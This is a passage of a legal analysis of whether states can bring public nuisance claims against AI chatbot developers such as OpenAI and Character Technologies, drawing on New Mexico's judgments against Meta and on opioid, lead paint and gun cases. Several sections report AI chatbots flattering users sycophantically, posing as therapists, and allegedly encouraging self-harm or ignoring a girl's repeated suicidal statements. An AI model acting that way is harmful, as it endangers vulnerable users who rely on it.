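The jury trial on the consumer protection claim ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026. Jurors deliberated for less than a day before finding the 75,000 violations that produced the $375 million penalty. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim from 4 to 22 May and ruled on 6 August. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, well short of the 15-year program the state had proposed, and to change its platforms under five years of supervision. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the combined total at $942 million.

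The order of the trials helped New Mexico. Judge Biedscheid of the state's First Judicial District Court treated the jury's verdict as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable, since the Restatement counts illegal conduct as one ground for that finding. The judge did not decide whether the verdict alone would have been enough, after finding that the state had proved the Restatement's other grounds too. A state that wins penalties from a chatbot developer could try the same sequence, and Florida has pleaded the claims it would need.

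The comparison with chatbots has limits. Much of New Mexico's evidence concerned adults who used Instagram and Facebook to find and extort children, and the nuisance finding covers sexual exploitation as well as mental health. A chatbot doesn't put children in contact with adult strangers. The judge heard an expert describe how adults and teenagers could draw Meta's own chatbots into sexualized conversations, but that was a small part of a very large record. OpenAI can fairly say that the judge never had to decide whether a chatbot alone could create a public nuisance.

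Meta immediately said it would appeal. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that Attorney General Raúl Torrez expects the process to take "months, if not years" and wanted the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime. Meta instead asked to post a $1.8 billion bond, almost twice the total, to stop the state from collecting during the appeal. Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B* reports that Meta had not yet filed the appeal as of 26 August, and that the usual deadline is 30 days from the ruling. The opioid awards in Oklahoma and Ohio each lasted a little over two years before a state supreme court ended them. On a similar schedule, the courts would not settle whether New Mexico's nuisance judgment stands until late 2028.

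The total is small for a company of Meta's size. WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* compares it with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion and notes that the share price fell by less than half a percent after the ruling. The greater risk to Meta was that other states would copy the result. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so the total comes to roughly $450 per person. The same rate nationwide would cost Meta about $150 billion, or two and a half years of profit.

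On 26 August, Meta settled with most other states for up to $17.1 billion, leaving out New Mexico and Florida. Torrez had declined to join the other states' litigation and had brought New Mexico's own case, according to Searchlight New Mexico, and one state senator asked why New Mexico was not better off in the joint effort. The New Mexico Department of Justice answered that its verdict was worth more than eight times as much per resident as the state would have received from the joint case. That compares a judgment under threat of appeal with money Meta has agreed to pay, so the real advantage is smaller and may disappear if an appeal succeeds.

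### The other New Mexico case

In October 2026 a different Santa Fe judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a case unrelated to the nuisance judgment. The 2021 suit alleged that Facebook misled people about who could see their data and about how it handled hate speech and misinformation. The jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading. It multiplied those 26 by the number of New Mexicans who might have seen them to reach more than 43 million violations, as Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) explain in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*. At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was more than $219 billion, which the judge reduced.

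Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion, and the legal experts whom Knauth and Novak Jones interviewed thought it had strong grounds for a reduction on appeal. One, law professor Eric Goldman, suspected the state had counted the same people repeatedly. Even so, the case shows why penalties can threaten a company more than nuisance claims do: an abatement fund must bear some relation to the cost of repairing a harm, while a penalty grows with the size of the audience. Florida's maximum penalty is twice New Mexico's, so one million willful violations in Florida would cost OpenAI up to $10 billion, not including any award on the nuisance count.

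### School districts and other states against social media companies

The remaining social media suits are mainly in two coordinated proceedings in California, one in federal court in Oakland and one in state court in Los Angeles. Judges in the two courts disagreed about whether school districts could use nuisance law. In June 2024 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles court dismissed suits by school districts, largely because the districts were seeking to recover for their students' injuries rather than their own. Five months later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in Oakland, let most of the districts' nuisance claims go forward.

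Neither judge was deciding whether the companies had caused a nuisance. A jury in Oakland was due to begin hearing a Kentucky school district's claims on 15 June 2026, but YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled, and Meta followed on 21 May, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). Meta was in the last two days of the New Mexico nuisance trial at the time, and by settling it avoided having a second court consider much the same evidence a few weeks later.

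Massachusetts got further than most states with a nuisance claim. In October 2024, a judge there allowed its nuisance and consumer protection claims against Meta to proceed. But Massachusetts was one of the 47 states that joined the August 2026 settlement, so its nuisance claim will probably never produce a judgment.

The joint case that led to that settlement rested on state consumer protection statutes and the federal law on children's privacy, not on nuisance, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). On 10 August, four days after the New Mexico judgment, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's appeal over Section 230 and refused to delay the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The trial opened on 18 August, and *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat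 as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins* (Mekelburg, 2026) reported on the stakes. In the first week jurors heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and lawyers expected to call Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reported the deal on 26 August, before Zuckerberg had testified.

It is hard to say how much the New Mexico ruling contributed to Meta's settlement. The ruling came less than three weeks earlier and showed Meta that a judge could find its platforms harmful to a whole state. But Meta also faced a jury, potentially enormous penalties and testimony from its chief executive, any of which might have been enough to make it settle. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October chose the kinds of claim that had just succeeded against Meta and did not include a nuisance claim.

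The deal did not end the suits by individuals and school districts, which number in the thousands according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). In a personal-injury case rather than a nuisance suit, a Los Angeles jury had already blamed Meta for a young user's addiction, and the company appealed in July. School districts have continued to win settlements without a verdict. In November YouTube was completing a multibillion-dollar settlement with districts across the country, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026), little more than two years after the Los Angeles court dismissed suits of the same kind.

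## Whether harm from private conversations injures the public

A developer's main objection to a public nuisance claim is that its chatbot injures people one at a time. A public right is one that everyone shares, while a harmful conversation injures the individual user. The developer can argue that many private injuries do not add up to a public one, however serious each is. On this view, a developer whose product hurts thousands of users may owe all of them compensation without having created a public nuisance.

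Few lawyers would dispute that public rights are shared or that most chatbot conversations are private. Lawyers disagree about whether harm to many individual users can amount to a public injury, and about whether the harm extends beyond those users.

### Support for the objection

The Oklahoma Supreme Court stated the objection most fully in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), which threw out the opioid judgment against the company. The majority described a public right as a right to a public good, such as air, water or a public right-of-way. Oklahoma had argued that the company interfered with public health. The majority replied that the court's earlier health cases had involved things like diseased animals and sewage, which have no benefit, while opioids relieve pain. In the majority's view, the state was really seeking the cost of treating "certain, though numerous, individuals".

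The court borrowed much of this from law professor Donald Gifford, who argued in 2003 that people buy and use products individually, so the harm stays individual even if the product is widely used and its maker has behaved unreasonably. The number of violations, he wrote, "does not transform the harm from individual injury to communal injury". On that view, a state could prove everything it alleges about sycophancy and still lose its public nuisance claim.

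Oklahoma's nuisance statute does not mention public rights, though. Under the statute, a nuisance is public if it affects an entire community or a large group of people, and the court took the public-right requirement from the common law. Justice James Edmondson, the only dissenter, thought his colleagues had read the statute too narrowly, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021). California's statute has nearly the same wording, so its courts also face the choice of whether to add that requirement.

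The Oklahoma judges also relied on *City of Chicago v. Beretta*, a 2004 decision in which the Illinois Supreme Court dismissed nuisance claims against gunmakers. Chicago and Cook County had accused the companies of knowingly oversupplying the market. As FindLaw's *A defeat in Illinois for suits asking the gun industry* explains, Justice Garman doubted that freedom from the threat of crime was a public right, because crime harms only a few individuals. The court also warned that such a right would let governments sue brewers, bars and liquor stores over drunk drivers.

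The Oklahoma judges overstated *Beretta*'s authority on public rights. In the passage quoted in JURIST's *Illinois Supreme Court dismisses gunmaker lawsuits* (2004), the Illinois court assumed for the sake of argument that the plaintiffs could prove a public right. It still dismissed the claims because it found no recognized duty to support their allegations of negligence.

A public nuisance requires more than harm to many people. In the Restatement's example, pollution that stops fifty or a hundred landowners from using a stream's water on their own land is not a public nuisance for that reason alone. It becomes one if it closes a public bathing beach or kills the fish in a navigable stream, because every member of the community has then lost something. OpenAI can argue that its users are like the landowners, so a state has to identify a loss to the whole community.

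Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, has proposed a stricter test drawn from economics. Under it, the defendant must have created a "public bad", a harm that nobody can confine to particular people and that does not lessen as more people are exposed. Smoke over a town meets this test, but a conversation about suicide with an AI companion does not, because a neighbor who never opens the app is not exposed to it.

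Merrill also objects to judges deciding what the public's rights are. In *The New Public Nuisance*, Merrill (2023) writes that the Restatement's definition is so vague that it is "basically a Rorschach blot". He asks whether convenience stores are a nuisance because sugary drinks contribute to obesity, or phone makers because drivers get distracted. He would accept a public nuisance claim if a legislature had declared the product a nuisance. He also criticizes vague statutes, including those covering anything that tends to "injure the health of the citizens in general", wording that Florida also uses.

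### Replies from history and from lead paint

Leslie Kendrick, also a law professor, argues in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), the article Merrill was answering, that this idea of public rights is too modern. Kendrick doubts that a medieval claim would match a twentieth-century economic concept. Older writers called these rights "common", and their lists of common nuisances included wrongs that reach victims one at a time. For example, the seventeenth-century English legal writer William Sheppard listed the sale of adulterated food, drink and drugs. Only the customers who swallow them get sick, but the seller has put a much larger group at risk. Kendrick argues that this shared risk makes the injury public.

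A chatbot is more like adulterated drink than a blocked road. The drink and the chatbot both reach people through a private purchase or choice, and the victims can't tell in advance that something is wrong with the product.

Kendrick also cites *Wesson v. Washburn Iron Co.* (1866), in which Massachusetts's highest court said that private injuries could become so great and extensive that they amounted to "a wrong against the community". OpenAI's lawyers would point out that the court was describing an act in a particular place that injured many people nearby. ChatGPT's users are scattered across a state and may have nothing in common except the product.

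State courts have reached different conclusions in similar cases over lead paint, which poisons children inside private homes. Chicago argued that lead paint in more than a million homes threatened public safety, according to an opinion on the Illinois Courts website. An appeals court refused in 2005 to treat individual rights as a public right, and Rhode Island's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2008. But in 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against paint makers in *People v. ConAgra*, treating housing as a resource the whole community depends on.

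The California ruling, *ConAgra*, answers the objection that chatbot conversations take place at home, but it does not settle whether a community depends on its members' mental health as it depends on housing. A trial judge in California would have to follow *ConAgra* where it applies, while a judge in Florida could choose between it and the Oklahoma decision.

### New Mexico's answer

Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who decided New Mexico's nuisance case against Meta, accepted that he had to find a public right, and he found one. Meta had argued that a collection of individual injury claims was not enough. It had also compared itself to a polluting factory to limit what the judge could order. Meta argued that a court could make a factory stop its emissions and cure the existing harm, but could not demolish it or make it pay for unrelated illnesses.

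The New Mexico First Judicial District Court agreed with Meta on both points and applied the factory comparison to Meta. In the court's version, Meta's platforms are the factory, posts and advertising are its products, and psychological harm and child sexual exploitation are its pollution. The judge wrote that this pollution spreads beyond the platforms to families, schools, hospitals and the police.

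Much of the evidence therefore came from people who run public services. An assistant principal described students checking social media throughout class. A police commander said officers needed a warrant to read about three-quarters of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation because Meta had sent them without human review.

The testimony about children waiting in emergency rooms for psychiatric beds comes closest to answering Merrill. When beds run out, a teenager who has never used Instagram waits longer for one. Even if the original injury is private, the shortage affects everyone who needs care. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's article for a privacy professionals' association, connects the ruling to western states' long history of using nuisance law against people who spoil or exhaust scarce resources such as water.

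This reasoning could cover almost any product that hurts enough people. Alcohol sends many people to emergency rooms, as opioids did in Oklahoma, where the state still lost its case. Judge Biedscheid addressed this problem through the claim's other elements, which also required New Mexico to prove that Meta acted unreasonably and contributed substantially to the crisis. If a court defines public rights broadly, those elements have to do more to limit liability.

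He also reached his result despite finding that Meta's platforms help people keep in touch, support marginalized groups and bring customers to small businesses. The Oklahoma judges had distinguished opioids from sewage because opioids have a beneficial use. But most factories also make something useful, and that gives their owners little protection from nuisance claims.

A state suing a chatbot developer could reproduce some of the New Mexico evidence more easily than the rest. Instagram disrupted schools partly because posts there have an audience. The head of one New Mexico school testified that when someone posts something horrible or threatening on Instagram, the disruption always involves many people. A student's conversation with a chatbot has no audience, so it is less likely to start a fight at school. Evidence from hospitals is more promising, because a person in a suicidal crisis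 or a psychotic episode needs the same hospital care whatever the cause.

### The unlicensed doctor

As a second ground for his ruling, Judge Biedscheid held that Meta had injured the health, safety and welfare of the community, and that a state proving this need not also show interference with a public resource. For that he relied on a case about a man accused of practicing medicine without a license or any skill.

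W. Gano Compere opened an office in Bernalillo County in 1933 and treated physical and mental illnesses for money. The district attorney asked a court to stop him. In *State ex rel. Marron v. Compere* (1940), Justice Sadler wrote for a unanimous New Mexico Supreme Court that such treatment, carried on day to day by someone ignorant of medicine, endangered "the people of a whole community". Compere presumably saw his patients one at a time, as doctors do, and they shared only the risk of bad treatment. That makes the decision a useful precedent for a state suing over private conversations.

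In the Meta ruling, Judge Biedscheid overstated the 1940 decision by writing that the earlier court had found an injunction appropriate. The trial judge in that case had dismissed the complaint without hearing evidence, and the supreme court reinstated it. Justice Sadler said that the conduct alleged would be a public nuisance, but he left the lower court to hear the evidence and then "grant or deny relief". He also listed rulings from Illinois, Georgia, Mississippi and Nebraska in which judges had refused such injunctions. Meta can raise these points on appeal.

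Compere's lack of a license was also not enough, because the New Mexico Supreme Court had already held in *State v. Johnson* (1920) that practicing medicine without a license is not a nuisance in itself. The case against him survived because the district attorney also alleged that he was unskilled and that his treatment endangered lives.

Chatbots that pose as therapists, as Kentucky says some of Character.AI's did, fit this pattern fairly well. The professional title plays the same role as Compere's office door. To meet the rest of the test, a state would need to show that the characters often gave dangerous advice. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Kentucky cites a girl who mentioned an intention to kill herself more than 50 times without the company telling her parents or trying to connect her with help, though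 a competent counselor would have acted long before the fiftieth mention.

Character Technologies could reply that its characters are fiction and that users know it. Compere's patients, by contrast, thought they were seeing someone who could treat them. The company's argument is stronger for adults than for a child who asks a character whether it is real and is told that it is. Kentucky says this could happen.

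The precedent fits ChatGPT less well because Compere advertised himself as competent to treat the sick, while OpenAI sells a general assistant that some people turn to in distress. A state would have to persuade a judge that the quality of the advice matters more than the title of whoever gives it. The New Mexico decision also does not bind courts in Florida or California, although a judge there may find its reasoning persuasive.

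### Four cases

The competing rules lead to different results as the harm spreads beyond the user. In the table, "yes" means that a state could probably establish a public right. The state would still have to prove that the developer acted unreasonably and caused the harm.

| Harm | Oklahoma's rule | Kendrick's reading | New Mexico's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's suicide | No | Not by itself | No |
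| Dependence among a thousand adults | No | Probably | Only if the community feels the effects |
| Measurable strain on a state's emergency rooms | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Delusions that lead users to attack strangers | Doubtful | Yes, if the danger continues | Probably |

A single suicide belongs in a wrongful death suit, and no judge or scholar in this dispute would call it a public nuisance on its own. But it can be evidence of one if the developer gave every user the same faulty safeguard, because many other people would then face the same risk.

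The thousand dependent adults are the hardest group to classify. New Mexico's statute covers anything "affecting any number of citizens", which courts there have taken to mean a considerable number of people or an entire community. In 2025 the state's court of appeals noted that a nuisance also qualifies if it affects the interests of the community at large. Harm to a thousand people might do that if they all lived in one small town, where their families, employers and clinics would notice, but might not if they were spread across the state.

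The users' age matters too. Judge Biedscheid emphasized that Meta took advantage of teenagers' developing brains. A court will be less willing to protect adults from conversations they chose to have, even if the developer designed the chatbot to keep them talking.

Strain on emergency rooms gives a state its best chance of proving that a public right is at stake, but the state will have to separate the strain caused by the chatbot from strain with other causes. New Mexico has already blamed social media for much of its shortage of care, so if it sued OpenAI, the company would ask how many of the same patients the state was now attributing to ChatGPT.

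The strangers in the last case never talked to the chatbot, so the harm extended beyond a private conversation. *Beretta* is still an obstacle, because the Illinois judges doubted that the public has a right to be free from other people's crimes. A state could answer that a gunmaker supplies a tool to someone who already means to do harm, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may help create the belief that leads to the attack. The state would also need evidence that such attacks are likely to continue, since a single attack by a deluded user would not prove a lasting danger like the one a gunpowder store poses to its neighbors.

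### When the interference is unreasonable

Whether an interference was unreasonable may depend on what the developer knew and when. Kendrick points to a Restatement rule that if a company causes harm by accident, then learns of the harm and carries on, any further harm counts as intentional.

Under the rule, the order of events matters for OpenAI. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. In May it acknowledged that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The quick withdrawal counts in its favor. But OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o and kept offering the model in ChatGPT until February 2026. If a state can prove that the earlier version caused similar harm and that OpenAI knew, the state can argue that the company chose to let the harm continue.

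A warning from one worried employee shows only that somebody foresaw a risk, which falls short of the near-certainty that intentional harm requires. New Mexico had stronger evidence against Meta. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that labeled features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like", and a 2020 presentation to staff called teenagers very vulnerable to novelty and reward. Meta kept the features. New Mexico's nuisance statute requires the defendant to act "knowingly", but as Zweifel-Keegan points out, the common-law claim does not. The judge found that the state had proved both claims.

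In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies and other AI companies to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government. The letter does not prove that any user was harmed, but companies that received it will find it difficult to claim that they had no reason to know of the risk.

A consumer protection verdict can also be evidence of unreasonableness, as it was in New Mexico. But a developer could object that a jury may find that a company lied about safety without finding that its product made anyone ill. The New Mexico jury instructions partly addressed this objection by tying each violation to a young person's use of Meta's platforms. Florida would benefit from requesting a similar instruction against OpenAI. If jurors only count misleading statements, their verdict will be much weaker evidence of harm to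 public health.

### Chatbot statutes and compliance

State legislatures have begun to regulate AI companions, which gives attorneys general another way to prove unreasonable conduct. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps against sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

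New York has required similar disclosures and suicide protocols since November 2025, and its attorney general enforces them. Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy in August 2025, so a chatbot that poses as a therapist there may be illegal as well as unskilled. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closest to addressing the complaint about sycophancy because it restricts techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, including excessive praise.

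A breach of a statute helps a nuisance claim only if it is connected to the harm. A company that failed to publish its suicide protocol would have broken California's SB 243, but the omission might have injured nobody. A company with no protocol at all would be in much more trouble. Timing is also a problem for many of the families' suits, which concern conversations in 2024 and 2025, before SB 243 applied. Florida cannot treat a breach of SB 243 as illegal conduct in Florida, though it could cite the law as evidence that safeguards were feasible.

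These laws only partly meet Merrill's demand that legislatures define public rights. New York's legislature has declared the illegal or improper marketing of firearms a public nuisance, but neither New York nor California used that term in its chatbot laws.

Developers will argue that a company that follows these rules cannot be creating a nuisance. The Restatement partly supports them, since it advises courts to be slow to condemn conduct that complies with a comprehensive set of regulations. In *Beretta*, the Illinois court went further for "highly regulated" businesses such as firearms. It required proof that the defendant had broken the regulations or been negligent in some other way, unless the regulations themselves were invalid. Even under that rule, a company that obeys the regulations is not protected if it was otherwise careless.

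Chatbots are also regulated far less than guns or opioids. No agency approves them before release, and most of the companion laws are less than two years old and cover a few specific risks. SB 243's duties add to those under other laws, which leaves little room for a compliance defense in California. The statute also barely addresses emotional dependence in adults, so a developer could comply with it fully and still face a nuisance claim over that dependence.

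## Whether a chatbot is a product and who controls it

A state can lose a nuisance claim even if it proves a public right and unreasonable conduct. In some states, a product liability statute replaces common-law claims over harm from products, an effect lawyers call displacement. Courts in other states require that the defendant controlled the source of the harm when the harm occurred. Both rules have helped companies that sell physical goods, but they fit chatbot developers less well because most developers run the model themselves instead of handing it over to users.

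### How Ohio displaced nuisance claims

In 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court let Cincinnati bring a nuisance claim against gunmakers over how they designed, marketed and sold guns. The legislature then amended the state's 1988 product liability act twice. In 2005 it abolished all common-law product liability claims, and in 2006 it widened the definition of such a claim to include "any public nuisance claim" at common law over the design, marketing, supply or sale of a product.

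Lake and Trumbull Counties thought their suit against the pharmacy chains fell outside the amendment. The act's original definition covered suits for compensatory damages, while the counties wanted money to abate the opioid crisis. They read the new sentence as an example of the claims the original definition already covered. The federal trial judge let the suit go ahead, and the counties won a $650.6 million judgment.

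In the Supreme Court of Ohio's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024), Justice Deters, writing for the majority, rejected the counties' reading. He relied largely on the word "also", which he took to add a second kind of product liability claim to the first. Because nothing in the added sentence mentions compensation or a defective product, he concluded that it abolished every common-law nuisance claim over the sale of a product, whatever remedy the plaintiff sought. The counties' fallback argument was that pharmacies dispense drugs and don't sell them, but Deters answered that dispensing a drug for a price is a sale.

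Justice Stewart, joined by Justice Donnelly, would have allowed claims for abatement. She pointed out that Cuyahoga County had spent its opioid money on treatment facilities and that other counties had paid for drug courts and needle exchanges. She argued that no one would say those programs compensated the counties for anything. Her reading is hard to reconcile with the word "also", but it would be more persuasive in a state whose statute lacks Ohio's extra sentence.

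The decision removed the legal basis for the counties' judgment. Seven weeks later, the Sixth Circuit, which had asked for the ruling, took it up in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2025). Peter Weinberger, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, predicted a "devastating impact on communities", according to Fortune (2024). Court News Ohio described the counties as still free to sue under the act, but that is little help to them. The act provides for claims over defective products and missing warnings, and the counties' complaint was about how pharmacists had filled prescriptions.

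### Other states

Ohio's statute is unusually explicit, but several others could have a similar effect. Connecticut's product liability claim replaces all other claims against sellers for harm a product causes. Louisiana's statute sets out the only theories on which a manufacturer can be liable for damage from its products. Kansas, one of the states that sued OpenAI in October, defines a product liability claim to include almost any legal theory. Washington's definition is nearly as broad but exempts fraud, consumer protection claims and harm caused intentionally. That last exemption might help a state that could prove a developer knew its chatbot was harming people.

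In 2007, New Jersey's supreme court applied the state's product liability statute to public nuisance claims and threw out lead paint suits by towns and counties. Whether such statutes cover public nuisance claims is less settled in other states. These statutes mostly concern injuries to people and property, so a state asking for money to run clinics could argue, as Justice Stewart did, that its claim is different.

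Some courts have refused to apply nuisance law to products even where no statute required them to. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma quoted the American Law Institute's 2020 view that product liability law deals better with mass harm from dangerous products. It also repeated a federal court's warning, in a case about asbestos in a North Dakota school district, that nuisance could otherwise "devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". The Oklahoma court saw a clear national trend against such claims in rulings from Illinois, New Jersey, New York and elsewhere. James Beck agrees in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (Beck, 2022), writing that plaintiffs have been "pounding the square peg" of nuisance into product liability since the 1990s. But California's courts upheld a nuisance judgment over lead paint, and Ohio's accepted the gun claim until the legislature intervened.

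Florida, the only state with a nuisance claim over AI companions, has no displacement statute like Ohio's, but a 2001 decision by a Florida appeals court could help OpenAI. The court upheld the dismissal of Miami-Dade County's suit against gunmakers, in which the county had asked a judge to declare their business methods a nuisance and order them to redesign their guns. The court called this an attempt to regulate firearms through the judiciary, and OpenAI can make the same argument against an order to redesign ChatGPT.

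### Product, service or speech

Displacement applies only if a product caused the harm. Families suing chatbot developers usually argue that a chatbot is a product, because the developer is then strictly liable for a dangerous defect, even if the developer was careful. The law firm Anderson Kill explains that the Raine family's suit treats ChatGPT as a consumer product for this reason. Developers would rather avoid product liability law, which some call "highly punitive", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

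The usual starting point is the American Law Institute's definition of a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can count if people buy and use them in a similar way, but services don't. Courts had traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

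The leading ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway rejected the company's argument that software can never be a product, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the characters' words were protected speech. A Florida trial judge had made much the same distinction in 2022 in a suit over the Lyft ride-hailing app. The parties in *Garcia* settled, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling.

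Under this approach, an app's failure to check a user's age is clearly a design issue. A judge could treat sycophancy as either design or content. It results from how the developer trains the model, much as a weak brake can result from a manufacturer's choice of material, but the user encounters it only as words.

The social media cases have not settled whether platform features are products. In 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, in the federal proceeding in Oakland, assessed the platforms feature by feature and let some product claims proceed. Judge Kuhl, in the Los Angeles proceeding, rejected the product claims and allowed negligence claims instead. In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* still describes the courts as "at a crossroads" on the question.

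No court has reported a decision on whether ChatGPT is a product. The February 2026 order that grouped the families' suits is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026), but the title does not settle the question. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the proceeding will rewrite product law for AI. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google, which a father has sued over his son's suicide, argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuited to product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

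### The dilemma for plaintiffs

In a state where a product liability statute displaces nuisance claims over products, families who persuade courts that a chatbot is a product also help the developer defend against a government's nuisance claim. If courts instead accept the developer's argument that the chatbot is a service, the statute no longer applies, but the government must then answer the argument that the service consists of speech.

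Developers also risk contradicting themselves. A company that has told one court its chatbot is not a product will find it awkward to argue in an Ohio court that the product liability act bars the county's claim. Judges can hold a party to a position that won it an earlier case, though a developer could correctly argue that the legal definition of a product differs from state to state.

Ohio's definition of "product" seems to favor governments that sue over chatbots. The state's product liability act limits the term to tangible personal property, and a conversation with software on a distant server is hard to describe that way. An Ohio judge could therefore decide that the 2024 ruling, which held that the act bars public nuisance claims over the sale of products, does not apply to chatbots. But Ohio families would then be unable to bring product claims under the act.

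The dilemma is least serious for Florida, which has pleaded both product liability and nuisance. Plaintiffs may plead alternative theories, and no Florida statute defeats one claim because the other succeeds. Local governments in New Jersey or Connecticut would have to be more careful about whether they call a chatbot a product.

Legislatures could settle whether a chatbot is a product but have mostly avoided the question. The companion-chatbot laws in California and New York impose duties on operators without classifying the chatbot. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to class AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. On 30 November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) was still calling for a statutory duty of care to replace companies' voluntary commitments.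 Classifying chatbots as products in federal law would help families more than states. It might also encourage judges to read state displacement statutes more broadly, unless Congress preserved nuisance claims.

### The control requirement

In February 2006, Rhode Island won the first big verdict against lead paint makers when a jury found that lead pigment in buildings across the state was a public nuisance and that three manufacturers should have to abate it. In 2008, in *State v. Lead Industries Association*, the state's supreme court held that the trial judge should have dismissed the case at the start. The court found no public right at stake, and it also required that a defendant control the thing causing the nuisance when the damage occurs. The companies lacked that control because they had sold their pigment long before any children swallowed it.

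The judges considered control critical because the main remedy is abatement, and the party in control is best placed to abate the nuisance, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. New Jersey's supreme court had adopted a similar rule a year earlier. Its chief justice dissented because he thought that helping to create the nuisance was enough to make a company liable.

California's approach is closer to the dissent's. Its courts ask whether a company created the nuisance or assisted in creating it, so paint makers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes could be liable decades after selling it.

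The Supreme Court of Oklahoma applied the stricter rule to opioids. Johnson & Johnson could not control how wholesalers shipped its drugs, doctors prescribed them, pharmacies dispensed them or patients took them. It had sold only 3% of the state's prescription opioids, yet the trial judge had made it pay for harm from all of them. The company had also stopped promoting opioids years earlier, so there was no conduct left to stop. The court said a manufacturer has no common-law duty to monitor what customers do with a product after the sale.

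A developer's control over a chatbot depends on how people access it. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The table applies Rhode Island's rule to a pill and to three kinds of AI companion.

| Case | Who runs it when the harm occurs | What the maker can still change | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opioid pill | Nobody; the patient takes it after a doctor prescribes it and a pharmacy dispenses it | Labels and marketing for future sales | No |
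| A companion app hosted by its developer | The developer | The model, its instructions, the user's access | Yes |
| Another company's companion, built on a developer's interface | The developer runs the model and the app maker runs the app | The developer can change or withdraw the model; the app maker can change the character and the age check | Probably shared |
| An open-weight model on a home computer | The user | Future versions, which the user may ignore | No |

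### The hosted developer

The developer of a hosted chatbot has more control over its product than opioid makers had over theirs. Every message passes through the developer's computers, where its model generates every reply. The developer can also change the model quickly for all users, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users too much.

The Kentucky case against Character Technologies is another example. A newly unredacted version of the state's complaint describes conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce that behavior in October 2026 and notes that the company had added safety measures in the meantime. One reporter's test is weak evidence of how safe the app has become, but it suggests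 that the company could alter a service people were already using, whereas a drug company can't alter pills it has already sold. Under federal evidence rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety fix to prove negligence or a defect, but may use it to prove control if the defendant disputes that.

A developer can also block a single user's access. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation, but the woman's lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. A San Francisco judge ordered that the account stay blocked and gave OpenAI about a week to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Unlike Johnson & Johnson,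 OpenAI could cut off a user's access and had a record of what its chatbot had said.

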